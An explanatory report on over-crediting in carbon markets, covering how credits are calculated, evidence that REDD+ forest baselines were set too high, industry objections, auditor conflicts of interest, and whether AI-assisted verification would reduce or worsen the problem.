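# Will AI-Assisted Verification Reduce or Worsen Over-Crediting in Carbon Markets?

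## How a carbon credit is calculated and checked

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on the scale of carbon dioxide) that a project has, according to its developer, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Projects include protected forests, wind farms, schemes that hand out efficient cookstoves, and facilities that draw carbon dioxide from the air. *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026) counts more than 5.9 billion credits since 2005. Nearly 2.5 billion came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, and over 2.2 billion from independent, non-governmental programmes. Some governments accept credits from firms that are subject to a legal emissions limit, but most buyers now are companies that choose to offset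 their own emissions. Voluntary use made up 76% of the nearly 250 million credits used in 2024, according to *Carbon credit markets*, a 2025 scientific review by 10 New Insights in Climate Science.

Buying a carbon credit to offset an emission leaves the atmosphere no worse off only if the credit represents a tonne that was actually avoided or removed. Over-crediting means that a project receives more credits than the tonnes it avoided or removed, so the surplus credits don't offset anything. Auditors check projects to prevent this, and they are starting to use satellite analysis, automated checks and AI systems. Whether these tools reduce over-crediting or worsen it depends largely on which part of the calculation causes the excess.

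### Who does what

The developer, which may be a company, a charity or a public agency, plans and runs the project and applies for the credits. The registry writes the rules, reviews each project and issues the credits. Its rules for each type of project are in a document called a methodology, which specifies how to estimate what would have happened without the project and what to measure once the project is running. Broekhoff and colleagues report that five registries issue 98% of independent credits. The largest is Verra, a non-profit organisation that runs the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS) crediting programme.

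The auditor, called a validation and verification body (VVB) in the industry, is an outside firm that checks the project against the registry's rules. Developers typically hire these firms themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Carbon Offsets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. An accreditation body judges whether a firm has the competence and procedures for the work, usually against standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025) takes its core requirements from three of these standards, ISO 14064-2, 14064-3 and 14065. It divides projects into eighteen sectors, and auditors need separate approval for each, so approval to audit chemical plants does not entitle a firm to audit a forest.

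The buyer, at the end of this process, knows the least about a credit's quality. *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) classes carbon credits as credence goods, whose quality the customer cannot judge even after buying them. Medical procedures that a patient may or may not have needed are another example. A credit records a past event, usually far away, and the buyer learns nothing more about that event by using the credit. Since 2021, commercial rating agencies such as BeZero, Sylvera and MSCI have sold grades for individual projects, but their methods are proprietary and their grades sometimes disagree. A separate oversight body, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, labels whole methodologies as high-quality. This helps buyers avoid credits issued under bad rules, but it can miss a bad project that uses an approved methodology. Prices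 only partly reflect all this information, and the paper cites evidence that the lowest-quality credits can still cost more than the highest-quality ones.

### From design to issuance

Suppose a developer wants credits for protecting 10,000 hectares of tropical forest under Verra's rules. The developer first chooses a methodology and writes a project description, which sets out the forest's boundaries, what the developer will do to protect it, and how the developer will monitor the result. The description also estimates how much forest would be lost without the project, which is called the baseline, and makes the case for additionality, meaning that the protection would not happen without the credit revenue.

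Verra publishes the description for thirty days of public comment. The auditor then audits the project's design, a step called validation, and the developer applies for registration. After that the project runs, often for several years, while the developer collects data on forest loss and writes a monitoring report. A second audit, called verification, checks the reported results.

The developer now sends its documents to the registry. Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025) lists among them the monitoring report, the auditor's verification report, the calculation spreadsheets, a file with the project's coordinates, evidence that the developer owns the right to the reductions and, for a forest, an assessment of the risk that the stored carbon is later released. Verra confirms that the auditor was accredited for the relevant sector on the date of its report. Verra's staff then review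 the request, in more depth where they see more risk. If they object to something, they send their findings to the auditor, who has 90 days to respond. Verra can send the request back after three unsuccessful rounds. If the request passes, the registry's software runs automated checks and gives each credit a serial number. The credits enter the developer's account once it has paid a levy. A buyer who uses a credit retires it, which permanently removes it from the market.

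The auditor checks whether the project follows the methodology. The registry's reviewers check whether the auditor assessed this properly and described how. The accreditation body checks whether the auditor is fit to make that assessment. If the methodology allows a generous baseline, everyone involved can work honestly and carefully and still approve too many credits.

### The formula, and a forest that earns 7.5 times too much

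Methodologies differ in detail, but for projects that avoid emissions they come down to one subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage − reserve for reversals

Baseline emissions are an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The true figure, known as the counterfactual, cannot be observed. Project emissions are those that occur with the project in place. Leakage covers emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, for instance when loggers move to the next valley. The reserve is a share of the credits put into a common pool as insurance in case a fire or a later owner releases the stored carbon. Deductions for leakage and the reserve are often too small. Delacote and colleagues cite one study in which only about a quarter of projects had any leakage deducted, and others that found the reserves of several programmes too small for the long-term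 risk.

In a simplified example that ignores leakage and the reserve, the baseline predicts that the 10,000-hectare forest will lose 2% a year, or 200 hectares. The observed loss is 0.5%, or 50 hectares. Without the project, the forest would have lost 0.7%, or 70 hectares.

| | Loss without the project | Observed loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 200 ha | 50 ha | 150 ha |
| In truth | 70 ha | 50 ha | 20 ha |

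The project saved 20 hectares of forest that would otherwise have been lost, but the developer claims 150. The over-crediting ratio, which is the claimed amount divided by the actual amount, is therefore 150 / 20 = 7.5. If each hectare holds carbon equivalent to 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer receives 60,000 credits a year for preventing 8,000 tonnes of emissions.

If the auditor had a perfect satellite map of the project, it would show a loss of 50 hectares, the figure already in the report, and the claim would stay at 150. If the developer's own map had missed ten hectares of clearing, the claim would have been 160, and the perfect map would have cut the ratio from 8 to 7.5. No image of the project area can show the 70 hectares that would have been lost without the project. Images of similar forests with no project can help estimate the 0.7% loss rate, but the estimate can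 affect the number of credits only if the crediting rule uses it.

The same arithmetic shows why published ratios warrant some caution. If the true counterfactual were 0.6% a year, the correct figure would be 10 hectares and the ratio would be 15. If it were 1.0%, the correct figure would be 50 hectares and the ratio would be 3. Two competent evaluators whose estimates differ by 0.4 percentage points a year can therefore report ratios that differ by a factor of five, although both would find that the project received far too many credits.

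### Three sources of excess credits

In the forest example, only the counterfactual is wrong. Forest baselines often go wrong because they project past losses from a badly chosen comparison area, but the problem isn't limited to tropical forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes how it arises in California's programme for better management of timber forests, where the baseline is often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Stapp and colleagues studied 90 projects and found that the enrolled lands had been logged less than average for decades before they joined, so their owners could collect credits without changing anything. Economists call this adverse selection, since a baseline set at the regional average attracts owners whose forests already hold more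 carbon than that.

Chan and Huenteler compared Chinese wind farms that received CDM money with others that did not, and found no significant evidence that the funded farms were less financially viable. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, its true saving is zero, however accurately its meter counts the electricity. Credits can also distort the activity that the baseline describes. Broekhoff and colleagues report that once refrigerant factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that arises as a by-product, they produced more of it and then destroyed it.

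A measurement error is different because the quantity exists and someone could have measured it more accurately. Probst and colleagues report that Bomfim and colleagues examined a sample of twelve projects and found developers' figures for the carbon in a hectare of forest to be 23% to 30% above the values in the scientific literature. These errors multiply with errors in the baseline. A carbon figure 25% too high would raise the ratio in the forest example from 7.5 to about 9.4, which suggests that the baseline error matters more there.

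For some project types, including cookstoves, better instruments would remove much of the over-crediting. Cookstove credits depend on how much less firewood each household burns. Most methodologies estimate this from laboratory efficiency ratings or occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. In a randomised trial of a CDM-approved stove project in India, 40% of the households that received the new stove also kept using the old one, and the trial found no significant fall in fuelwood use. A methodology from the registry Gold Standard that requires direct metering of stove or fuel use had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

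The remaining source is false information about the project, such as stoves that nobody delivered, equipment that is not at its recorded location, or a survey that never took place. Evidence from somewhere other than the developer helps against invented numbers, but better calibration does not. Fraud is the obvious cause, and Broekhoff and colleagues quote press coverage from 2008 that called deceitful claims by CDM developers "standard practice". But the information can also be false without intent to deceive. Delacote and colleagues note that the published boundaries of many projects are missing, incorrect or inconsistent with the area the project claims to cover.

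### How much over-crediting there is

The most systematic estimate comes from Probst and colleagues. They used a machine-learning tool to screen 64,993 papers, manually added relevant ones it had missed, and kept only studies with an experiment, a credible comparison group or a science-based benchmark. Fourteen of these studies covered a total of 2,346 carbon projects. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits from these projects represented real reductions, and that about 812 million of the 972 million credits probably did not. (Those totals put the share at 16.5%, so the paper's rounding is slightly off.) The results by project type below also show the over-crediting ratio that each share implies.

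| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Implied over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | 9.3 |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | 6.1 |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | 4.0 |
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68.3% | 1.5 |
| Wind power in China | no significant reduction | – |
| Forest management in the United States | no significant reduction | – |

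These numbers come from a sample that covers only 19% of all credits from the main programmes and only the project types that researchers happen to have studied. There were no suitable studies of waste management or industrial manufacturing. Where a study found no significant effect, the calculation counts the effect as zero, which may understate the real reductions. Other choices are too generous, since the deforestation studies accept the developers' carbon figures and the main cookstove study leaves out additionality and leakage. Evaluators also disagree. Two research teams independently estimated the real share of credits for the same 26 forest projects and got 10.5% and 18.5%, and the correlation between their project-level results was only 0.4. Both found that the projects received far too many credits, but they agreed much less on which projects were the worst.

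The 2025 reviews support the same conclusion, but they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. *10 New Insights in Climate Science* takes its headline figure from Probst and colleagues. It also extends the concern to tree planting and soil management, which remove carbon instead of avoiding emissions and which buyers had often regarded as safer. In a review quoted by Fernández Salguero (2025) in *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, Romm and colleagues conclude that estimates for the most widely used programmes are too high, "often by a factor of five to ten or more". Fernández Salguero rates that review low on method and Probst and colleagues high, so the factor is better taken as an expert summary than as a measurement.

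*The Carbon Credit Environmental Integrity (CENVI) Model* (Haase, Lauer and Schneider, 2025) uses the rules for issuing credits to estimate what share of them are real. For each combination of project type, registry and methodology, it estimates the share of credits that are correctly quantified, the share that are additional, the share whose effect lasts, and the share that no overlapping project has also received. It then multiplies the four shares. If they are 80%, 50%, 90% and 100%, for example, only 36% of the credits are real. The multiplication assumes that the four faults occur independently, which is convenient but may not be quite right, since a registry that is lenient on one point may well be lenient on others.

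Credits can also understate a project's reductions, as they did for some projects in the data of Probst and colleagues. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) presents a model in which payments for clean energy change prices, and therefore output, across the economy. It compares conventional accounting, which credits a project with the direct reductions that the payment causes, with the change in total emissions. Under many plausible assumptions the conventional figure is too high, and in extreme cases additional projects can raise total emissions. The conventional figure can also be too low. For example, standard accounting excludes wind turbines that would have been built without credits, because they are non-additional. If the credit price later rises, their operators have a reason to run them more, perhaps by cutting maintenance downtime. The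 extra power displaces fossil fuel, but no credit records that reduction.

This is a theoretical model with parameters from the US economy and a government as the only buyer, and it gives no reason to think that hidden under-crediting cancels out the over-crediting found in the field studies. It does show that even a strict count of additional projects can give the wrong number of tonnes. No auditor, human or machine, could detect the model's effects from a project's documents, because they occur through prices in other markets.

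### Where AI enters

Some automation is already routine. According to Verra's rules, developers using methodologies that Verra has digitized submit through an online platform that can calculate the reductions, which removes arithmetic errors. The more ambitious uses of AI come at other stages, and each has to be tested differently.

AI models that classify satellite images can map forest loss across a whole project every year, where a field team would visit a few plots. These maps make the credit calculation more accurate only if they measure the part of it that is wrong. A map of the project area corrects the estimate of project emissions, but it doesn't change the baseline unless the rules tie the baseline to what happens in comparable forests during the same years.

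AI can also check data and documents. Software can compare the spreadsheet with the monitoring report, the coordinates with the stated area, or this year's survey answers with last year's. It can do this for every record, whereas an auditor would check a sample. Haase and colleagues expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make comprehensive assessments of project documents possible, which is now slow work for experts. If all the material comes from the developer, the software can find contradictions but will miss a careful fraud that contains none. The check therefore also needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as an independent image or a call to a household.

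Finally, AI can draft the audit's findings. An AI agent, a language-model system that carries out a task in several steps, reads the evidence, compares it with the rule and writes a proposed conclusion for a person to approve. This works only if the person who signs still makes a check that could lead to rejection. Approval without such a check is rubber-stamping, which becomes easier when a tool produces well-written findings in minutes. Even a careful reviewer checks only whether the project followed the methodology, not whether the methodology is sound. For the forest above, a draft could accurately say that the developer applied the 2% baseline correctly, and the developer would still receive its 60,000 credits.

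## Forest protection projects: why the baselines were too high

Projects that earn credits for protecting tropical forest are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. The fullest study of why they received too many credits is *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026). It combines six evaluations of 44 projects, 45% of the REDD+ projects that were producing credits by 2020. Most of the 44 slowed deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support. For 17 projects with enough published data, the researchers also worked out which steps of the calculation produced the excess. Mapping the project forest, the step that better image analysis would most directly improve, accounted for about 2% of the excess.

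### How developers set the baseline

All 44 projects used one of four Verra methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). Verra required the land to be fully forested when a project started, so the land's own history contained almost no deforestation to extrapolate from. The developer therefore chose a reference area, land outside the project that supposedly faced the same pressures. VM0006 and VM0015 allowed conditions there to differ by up to 10% from the range found in the project, VM0007 allowed 20%, and VM0009 set no limit. The developer measured how much forest the reference area had lost, often over ten years, and used that to predict the project forest's future losses. The prediction could be an average of past losses or a rising trend line.

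Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer usually also made a risk map of the wider region, which gave each pixel a likelihood of clearing based on factors such as slope and distance to roads. The developer then allocated the predicted clearing across the map, starting with the riskiest pixels, and counted only the clearing inside the project's boundary towards its baseline.

The developer estimates this kind of baseline ex ante, meaning before the crediting period. In a 2023 technical review, Verra describes its crediting as ex post because it issues credits only after an auditor has confirmed the loss observed in the project. That is true of the observed loss, but the baseline from which it is subtracted was still a forecast.

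### How evaluators estimate what would have happened

Independent evaluators estimate the baseline after the fact, by finding unprotected forests that resembled the project when it began and measuring how much forest they lost while the project was running. If beef prices rise or a new government stops enforcing forest law, the change affects the comparison forests too, whereas a forecast from the previous decade cannot reflect it. Three of the six evaluations used matching and three used synthetic controls.

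Matching pairs small pieces of the project with small pieces of similar land elsewhere. Swinfield and colleagues used a version called PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne), which works as follows:

1. The evaluators take a large sample of satellite pixels, each 30 metres across, from the project area. For each pixel they record the country, ecological region, elevation, slope and travel time to the nearest health facility, which stands in for access to markets. They also record the state of the forest in and around the pixel at the start of the project, five years earlier and ten years earlier.
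2. They collect candidate pixels from the same country and ecological region, between 5 and 2,000 kilometres from the project. The gap of 5 kilometres keeps out land where the project may have displaced some clearing.
3. For each project pixel, they find the closest unused candidate with the same forest history. "Closest" refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences in elevation, slope and so on after scaling each one by how much it normally varies.
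4. They check that the two groups are alike as a whole. For each characteristic, they subtract the project's average from the control group's and divide by the typical spread. They throw the sample out if any result is outside the range from −0.25 to 0.25.
5. They measure how much forest each group lost after the project began. The loss in the control group minus the loss in the project is the avoided deforestation. They repeat the matching 100 times with different random samples and average the results.

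A synthetic control is a weighted blend of a few larger areas. Suppose a project forest was losing 0.5% a year before the project, while two unprotected forests were losing 0.4% and 0.8%. A blend of 75% of the first unprotected forest and 25% of the second also gives 0.5%. After the project starts, the unprotected forests lose 0.6% and 1.2% a year, so the blend loses 0.75%. If the project forest loses 0.3%, the estimate of avoided deforestation is the difference, 0.45% a year. In real evaluations, a computer chooses the weights so that the blend follows the project forest's whole history of loss and resembles the forest in features such as slope and forest cover.

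Evaluators cannot observe the counterfactual with either technique, so they must assume that they have accounted for every important confounder, meaning a factor that influences both where projects are and how much forest disappears there. Much of the dispute about these studies is about confounders that the evaluators may have missed.

### What the evaluations found

Of the 44 projects, 36 lost less forest than their controls, but the difference was statistically significant for only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly. Over-crediting was easier to establish, as 32 projects claimed significantly larger reductions in forest loss than the average of the independent estimates. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they had achieved.

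The study reports two over-crediting ratios. The average of the individual projects' ratios is 4.1 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0), so a typical project achieved about a quarter of what it claimed. The aggregate ratio, which divides total claims by total independently estimated benefits, is 10.7 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The aggregate is the relevant figure for someone who buys a mixture of all the credits. It is higher because the largest issuers exaggerated most and because it includes the eight projects with no apparent benefit. The average excludes those eight because dividing a claim by a negative number gives no meaningful ratio. Without the nine largest issuers, the aggregate falls to about 4.0.

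The six evaluations overlap in researchers as well as projects. Thales West led two of them, Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño led two more, and both are co-authors of the synthesis, whose team supplied the PACT estimates. One of the six has since been published as *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026). It found that 23 projects had claimed to avoid about 123,000 hectares of deforestation, 3.9 times the roughly 32,000 hectares they avoided. Two projects accounted for almost half of the claimed area, so this total also depends heavily on which large projects are in the sample.

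*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation by a separate team, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Some projects consist of several separate units, so there are 66 units in all. Press accounts of the study give percentages that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

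| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 32% | Units that lost significantly less forest than their controls (21 of 66) |
| 17% | Units that lost more forest than their controls (11 of 66) |
| 35% | Projects with baselines far above what the data supported (18 of 52) |
| 19% | The share that met their reported emissions targets |
| 13.2% | Tradable credits that the comparison with controls supports |

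Some accounts also contain mistakes. Nineteen percent of projects met their full targets and a larger share reduced deforestation, but a photo caption from iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, says that only 19% achieved a measurable impact. Eos' *REDD Results and Realities* reports that 35% of projects had baselines ten times too high, but iDiv's release gives the tenfold figure only for most of the Colombian projects. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* counts 54 projects instead of 52. iDiv's release estimates that 35 million of 228 million issued credits were real, or 15%, so the 13.2% probably refers to a slightly different total.

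The 13.2% share found by Tang and colleagues implies an over-crediting ratio of about 7.6, which is more favourable to the projects than the aggregate of 10.7. The two ratios aren't fully independent, because the synthesis that produced the aggregate includes their estimates for 37 projects. Down To Earth reports that earlier studies put the real share at 6% to 7%, and attributes the higher figure to a broader, more recent set of projects, the exclusion of those with incomplete data, and more robust analysis.

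### Where the excess came from

The reference areas were an obvious possible cause of the high baselines. Developers rarely publish the boundaries of these areas as usable data, so Swinfield and colleagues traced them from maps in the project documents. They could do this for 17 projects. They then compared each reference area with its project on the characteristics used in the matching.

The reference area for Project 958 in Peru was right next to the project, but loggers and farmers could reach it far more easily. The average travel time was 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of the reference period, compared with 95% of the project area when the project began. The matched controls were scattered across Peru but were almost identical to the project on every characteristic measured.

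The other projects show the same tendency. Their reference areas were more accessible and less forested than the projects, and 82% of them included places easier to reach than anywhere in the project. Past deforestation rates did not differ significantly, so checking those rates alone would not have revealed a problem. The reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the matched controls, but with only 17 projects, this difference is not statistically significant.

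The researchers' independent estimate of avoided deforestation was 0.18% of the forest a year, while the auditors certified 0.95%. To find out how much each step contributed to the gap, the researchers started with their own estimate and replaced its components one at a time with the developers'.

| Ingredient replaced | Avoided deforestation (% a year) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | – |
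| Map of the project area | 0.20 | about +2% |
| Choice of reference area | 0.64 | +57% |
| Map of the reference area | 0.35 | −37% |
| Advance modelling (certified claim) | 0.95 | +78% |

Developers' maps showed slightly less clearing inside the projects than the independent map did, which made the projects look slightly better. Replacing the matched controls with the developers' reference areas more than tripled the apparent benefit. The next row is negative because the developers' maps probably missed clearing in the reference areas too, and less recorded loss there lowers the baseline. The rest was attributed to modelling, in which developers used past losses in the reference area to forecast losses in the project.

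The negative row is the least certain. Project documents do not report how much forest loss the developers' maps showed in the reference areas. The researchers estimated it by assuming that the developers had recorded the same share of the loss there as in the project areas, where they had recorded a median of 58% of the loss on the independent map. Without this assumption, modelling would account for the rise from 0.64% to 0.95%, or about 40% of the gap instead of 78%. Modelling is a large source of excess credits in either case, but whether it was larger than the choice of reference area cannot be determined from the data.

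The researchers also caution that most effects within this group of 17 are not statistically significant on their own, although the overall gap is, and that the shares are differences between medians. The modelling share is a remainder, so it includes any error in the other steps. According to the paper's methods section, the losses in the reference areas come from the years before the projects, while those in the matched controls come from the years during them. If deforestation in a region fell between the two periods, part of the 57% comes from the older data and not from a poor choice of reference area.

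Both faults are in the baseline, whatever share of the excess each one caused. Forecasts based on past losses can also be too low. Down To Earth notes that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon more than doubled from 2019 to 2021 under President Jair Bolsonaro. A baseline drawn from the years before, when deforestation was lower, would not have predicted that increase. If such errors were random, they would tend to cancel out over many projects. But the baselines of the 44 projects were mostly too high, partly because of the freedom the rules gave developers.

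### A choice of approved answers

In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) tested how much freedom developers had in setting baselines. They took four registered projects, each using a different one of the four methodologies, and calculated seven alternative baselines for each project by applying all four methodologies with different permitted options. The highest baseline for a project was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than the baseline the developer had used.

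The results for two of the projects, in hectares of predicted deforestation over the first five years, show how unpredictable the methods were:

| Baseline | Project 1112, Brazil | Project 944, Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 3,199 | 17,056 |
| VM0006 (higher of two versions) | 354 | 3,742 |
| VM0007, risk map from a neural network | 8,713 | 2,843 |
| VM0007, risk map from similarity weighting | 320 | 11,853 |
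| VM0009 | 2,649 | 21,466 |

The two VM0007 rows use the same methodology and the same deforestation history. They differ only in the algorithm used to make the risk map, and both algorithms are forms of machine learning available in a standard software package. The neural network's baseline was 27 times as high as the other algorithm's for the Brazilian project, but only a quarter as high for the Peruvian one. Since neither algorithm always gives the higher baseline, a developer who wanted more credits would have had to try both and keep the higher result. More sophisticated software does not remove this problem, and a tool that produces hundreds of defensible risk maps in an afternoon would make it easier to exploit.

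As a safeguard, developers using VM0007 or VM0015 had to test their risk maps against past deforestation and adopt the most accurate map. The usual test, the Figure of Merit, gives 0% if none of the predicted clearing matches the real clearing and 100% if all of it does. Early versions of the two methodologies required a score of at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the type of landscape. Later versions tied the minimum to the share of the region cleared during the period used to build the model. If a region had lost 2% of its area, a score of about 2% could be enough. An earlier review by West covered nine projects whose baselines had all passed validation, and found that the highest score was 11.7% and three were below 1%.

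VM0009 fitted a logistic curve to past deforestation, which rises almost exponentially at first and can jump in the year the project starts. Neither VM0009 nor VM0015 set a minimum for how well the statistical model had to fit the data.

West and colleagues reconstructed these alternative baselines using their own deforestation data and had to approximate some of the developers' inputs. This weakens comparisons with the official figures more than comparisons among the alternatives, which share the same data for each project. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group critical of offsetting, funded the work. Swinfield and colleagues also found that most projects could have got a more credible result with another approved methodology or other settings. In four projects where they could test VM0006, its estimates did not differ significantly from the independent ones.

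An auditor checking Project 1112 would have asked whether the methodology was approved and applicable, the reference area was within the permitted range, a peer-reviewed algorithm had produced the risk map, and the map had reached the required score. Baselines of 320 hectares and 8,713 hectares could both have passed these checks. No rule made the lower one the right answer, so the auditor would have had no basis for rejecting the higher one.

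### The industry's objections

Registries and some forest scientists reject the evaluations, and parts of their criticism are sound. The most detailed criticism, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), disputes West's 2023 evaluation of 24 projects in six countries. Most of its authors work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's crediting programme.

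They begin with the satellite data. West's evaluation used Global Forest Change, a public map of tree loss that misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If the map has the same error rates in the project and in its control area, and the two are equally large, the false alarms largely cancel when one subtracts one area's loss from the other's. What remains is:

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

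For wet tropical forest, the map's makers report a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. At those rates, a project that truly saved 150 hectares would appear to have saved 124. For drier parts of Africa, a separate study found rates of 19% and 8%, so the same project would appear to have saved only 16 or 17 hectares. Applying the dry-forest correction to every estimate in the synthesis would cut the aggregate ratio from 10.7 to about 1.2, so an error that large could in principle account for nearly all the over-crediting. The wet-forest correction would cut the ratio only to about 8.9.

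The dry-forest figures cannot apply so widely, though, because only two of the six evaluations used Global Forest Change. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues instead used a map made for humid forest, and 33 of the 36 projects in their main analysis are in the Americas. They still found that claims were 3.9 times too high.

Swinfield and colleagues tested the objection in another way, by comparing a European Union map of tropical moist forest with the developers' own maps of 36 project areas. If public maps were less sensitive, they should have shown less deforestation. The EU map showed more, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps. With a broader definition of forest that counted only lasting clearance, the EU figures were lower and did not differ significantly from the developers'. This is good evidence that the EU map was not less sensitive, but it does not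 settle the question for Global Forest Change, and the researchers could not repeat the test in the reference areas.

Mitchard and colleagues also object to the comparison areas. Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is dense rainforest, but three of the four areas in West's synthetic control were savanna woodland. The project land was entirely within a logging concession, and none of the control land was. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests of whether deforestation in the synthetic controls had tracked deforestation in the project areas before the projects began, and 24 of the 30 controls failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven project areas. One in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

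These problems make it hard to judge whether a particular project worked. They are consistent with Probst and colleagues' report that two research teams agreed only weakly on individual projects. But they don't show that the developers' baselines were right, because those had matching problems too. West, Bomfim and Haya point out that the official reference area for Project 934 was about 650 kilometres from the project, and apparently more heavily populated and closer to major markets.

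Another complaint is that West's evaluation compared its results with the 89 million credits that developers had forecast, rather than the roughly 65 million that projects had issued. The forecast figure also appears in Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts study finds* (2023). Mitchard and colleagues also found an error in the conversion from hectares to tonnes. Correcting both problems raises the real share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still implies about ten credits for each tonne of real reductions. The later synthesis avoids the first problem because it uses the avoided deforestation that projects reported when they claimed their credits.

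The hardest objection to settle is Verra's argument that satellite-based studies leave out many local causes of deforestation, including farming practices, economic activity and access to technology. If developers chose forests because of threats that don't show up in the data, the matched control forests would be less threatened than the project forests, and the studies would understate the projects' benefits.

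Researchers can calculate how strong a factor missing from the data would have to be to explain a result, even though they can't measure the factor itself. The idea goes back to the debate over smoking in the 1950s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a shared genetic disposition might explain both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied that smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, so the hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the difference.

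Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues applied this reasoning to the 23 projects with usable claims. They first measured how strongly each known factor was related to project location and to deforestation, after allowing for the other factors, and found that accessibility was the strongest. They then recalculated each project's benefit, assuming that a hidden factor one, two or three times as strong as accessibility had made the project look worse than it was.

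| Assumed hidden factor | Projects still claiming too much (of 23) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| As strong as accessibility | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 6 |

For six projects, even an extreme assumption leaves a gap. For others, the conclusion depends on whether a hidden factor could plausibly be twice as strong as accessibility. The researchers know of no proposed factor that strong. It would also have to steer projects towards unusually threatened forests, while earlier research suggests that conservation projects tend to be in remote places where the threat is low. Verra's objection is harder to sustain because the new paper reanalyses the projects from a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño, which Verra's own technical review had judged "moderately reliable".

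The results are still somewhat uncertain because the sensitivity test covers only 23 projects and a mistake in the form of the statistical model could bias them. Displaced deforestation is less of a concern. If a project pushes clearing into its control areas, those areas lose more forest and make the project look more effective than it is, so the true over-crediting would be higher than the estimate.

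### What better imagery could have corrected

Better images of the project forests would have changed very little, because the developers' maps of their own land added only 0.02 percentage points to a gap of 0.77 percentage points in the 17 projects.

Better images of the reference areas might have made the over-crediting worse. If the developers' maps recorded only 58% of the clearing there, a more accurate map would have raised the measured loss by about 70%. Under the old rules, a higher past loss generally meant a higher baseline and more credits. The two mapping errors partly offset the effect of choosing a bad reference area, and correcting only those errors would have removed that offset.

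Map data could have helped developers choose reference areas. Data on travel time, slope and forest cover are available for all of the tropics, and software could have used them to compare every proposed reference area with its project before validation. For Project 958, this comparison would have shown that the reference area was much easier to reach. The auditor could then have challenged any area outside the permitted 10% or 20%, except under VM0009, which set no limit to enforce. A biased area within the limits would still have passed.

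The larger correction requires images of similar forests outside the project, taken while the project is running. All six evaluations relied on public data of this kind, but none of the four methodologies included it in the credit calculation. Verra's replacement rules no longer let developers choose the reference area, but they still predict the baseline from past deforestation.

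## The auditors who approved 95 over-credited projects

Auditors had approved every forest project that the evaluations later found to be over-credited. In 2025, Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese examined whether a few poor auditing firms were behind such approvals or most of the profession was involved. Giles headed enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. They published a long report, *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*, and a short editorial in *Science*. They argue that such approvals happen because auditors cannot judge a developer's claims impartially when the developer chooses and pays them. Verra and the auditors' trade association published objections.

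### How the researchers chose the projects

Giles and Coglianese began with 95 projects in which either Verra or peer-reviewed research had already found serious over-claiming, Coglianese explains in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. The projects protected forests, cut methane by changing how farmers flood rice fields, or distributed cookstoves. The researchers then looked up who had audited them.

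The 95 projects had gone through 305 audits, about three each. Of 33 Verra-approved auditing firms, 21 had taken part in at least one of these audits, according to the researchers' summary, which REDD-Monitor reprints in *Caveat emptor*. The 33 are the firms that were active in December 2024, according to *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S.

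The resulting figure, 64%, is the share of Verra's active auditing firms that had worked on any of the 95 projects. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) at first reported that two-thirds of the auditors who worked on the projects had failed to identify the flaws, which would mean that the other third had caught them. Mongabay has since corrected the error.

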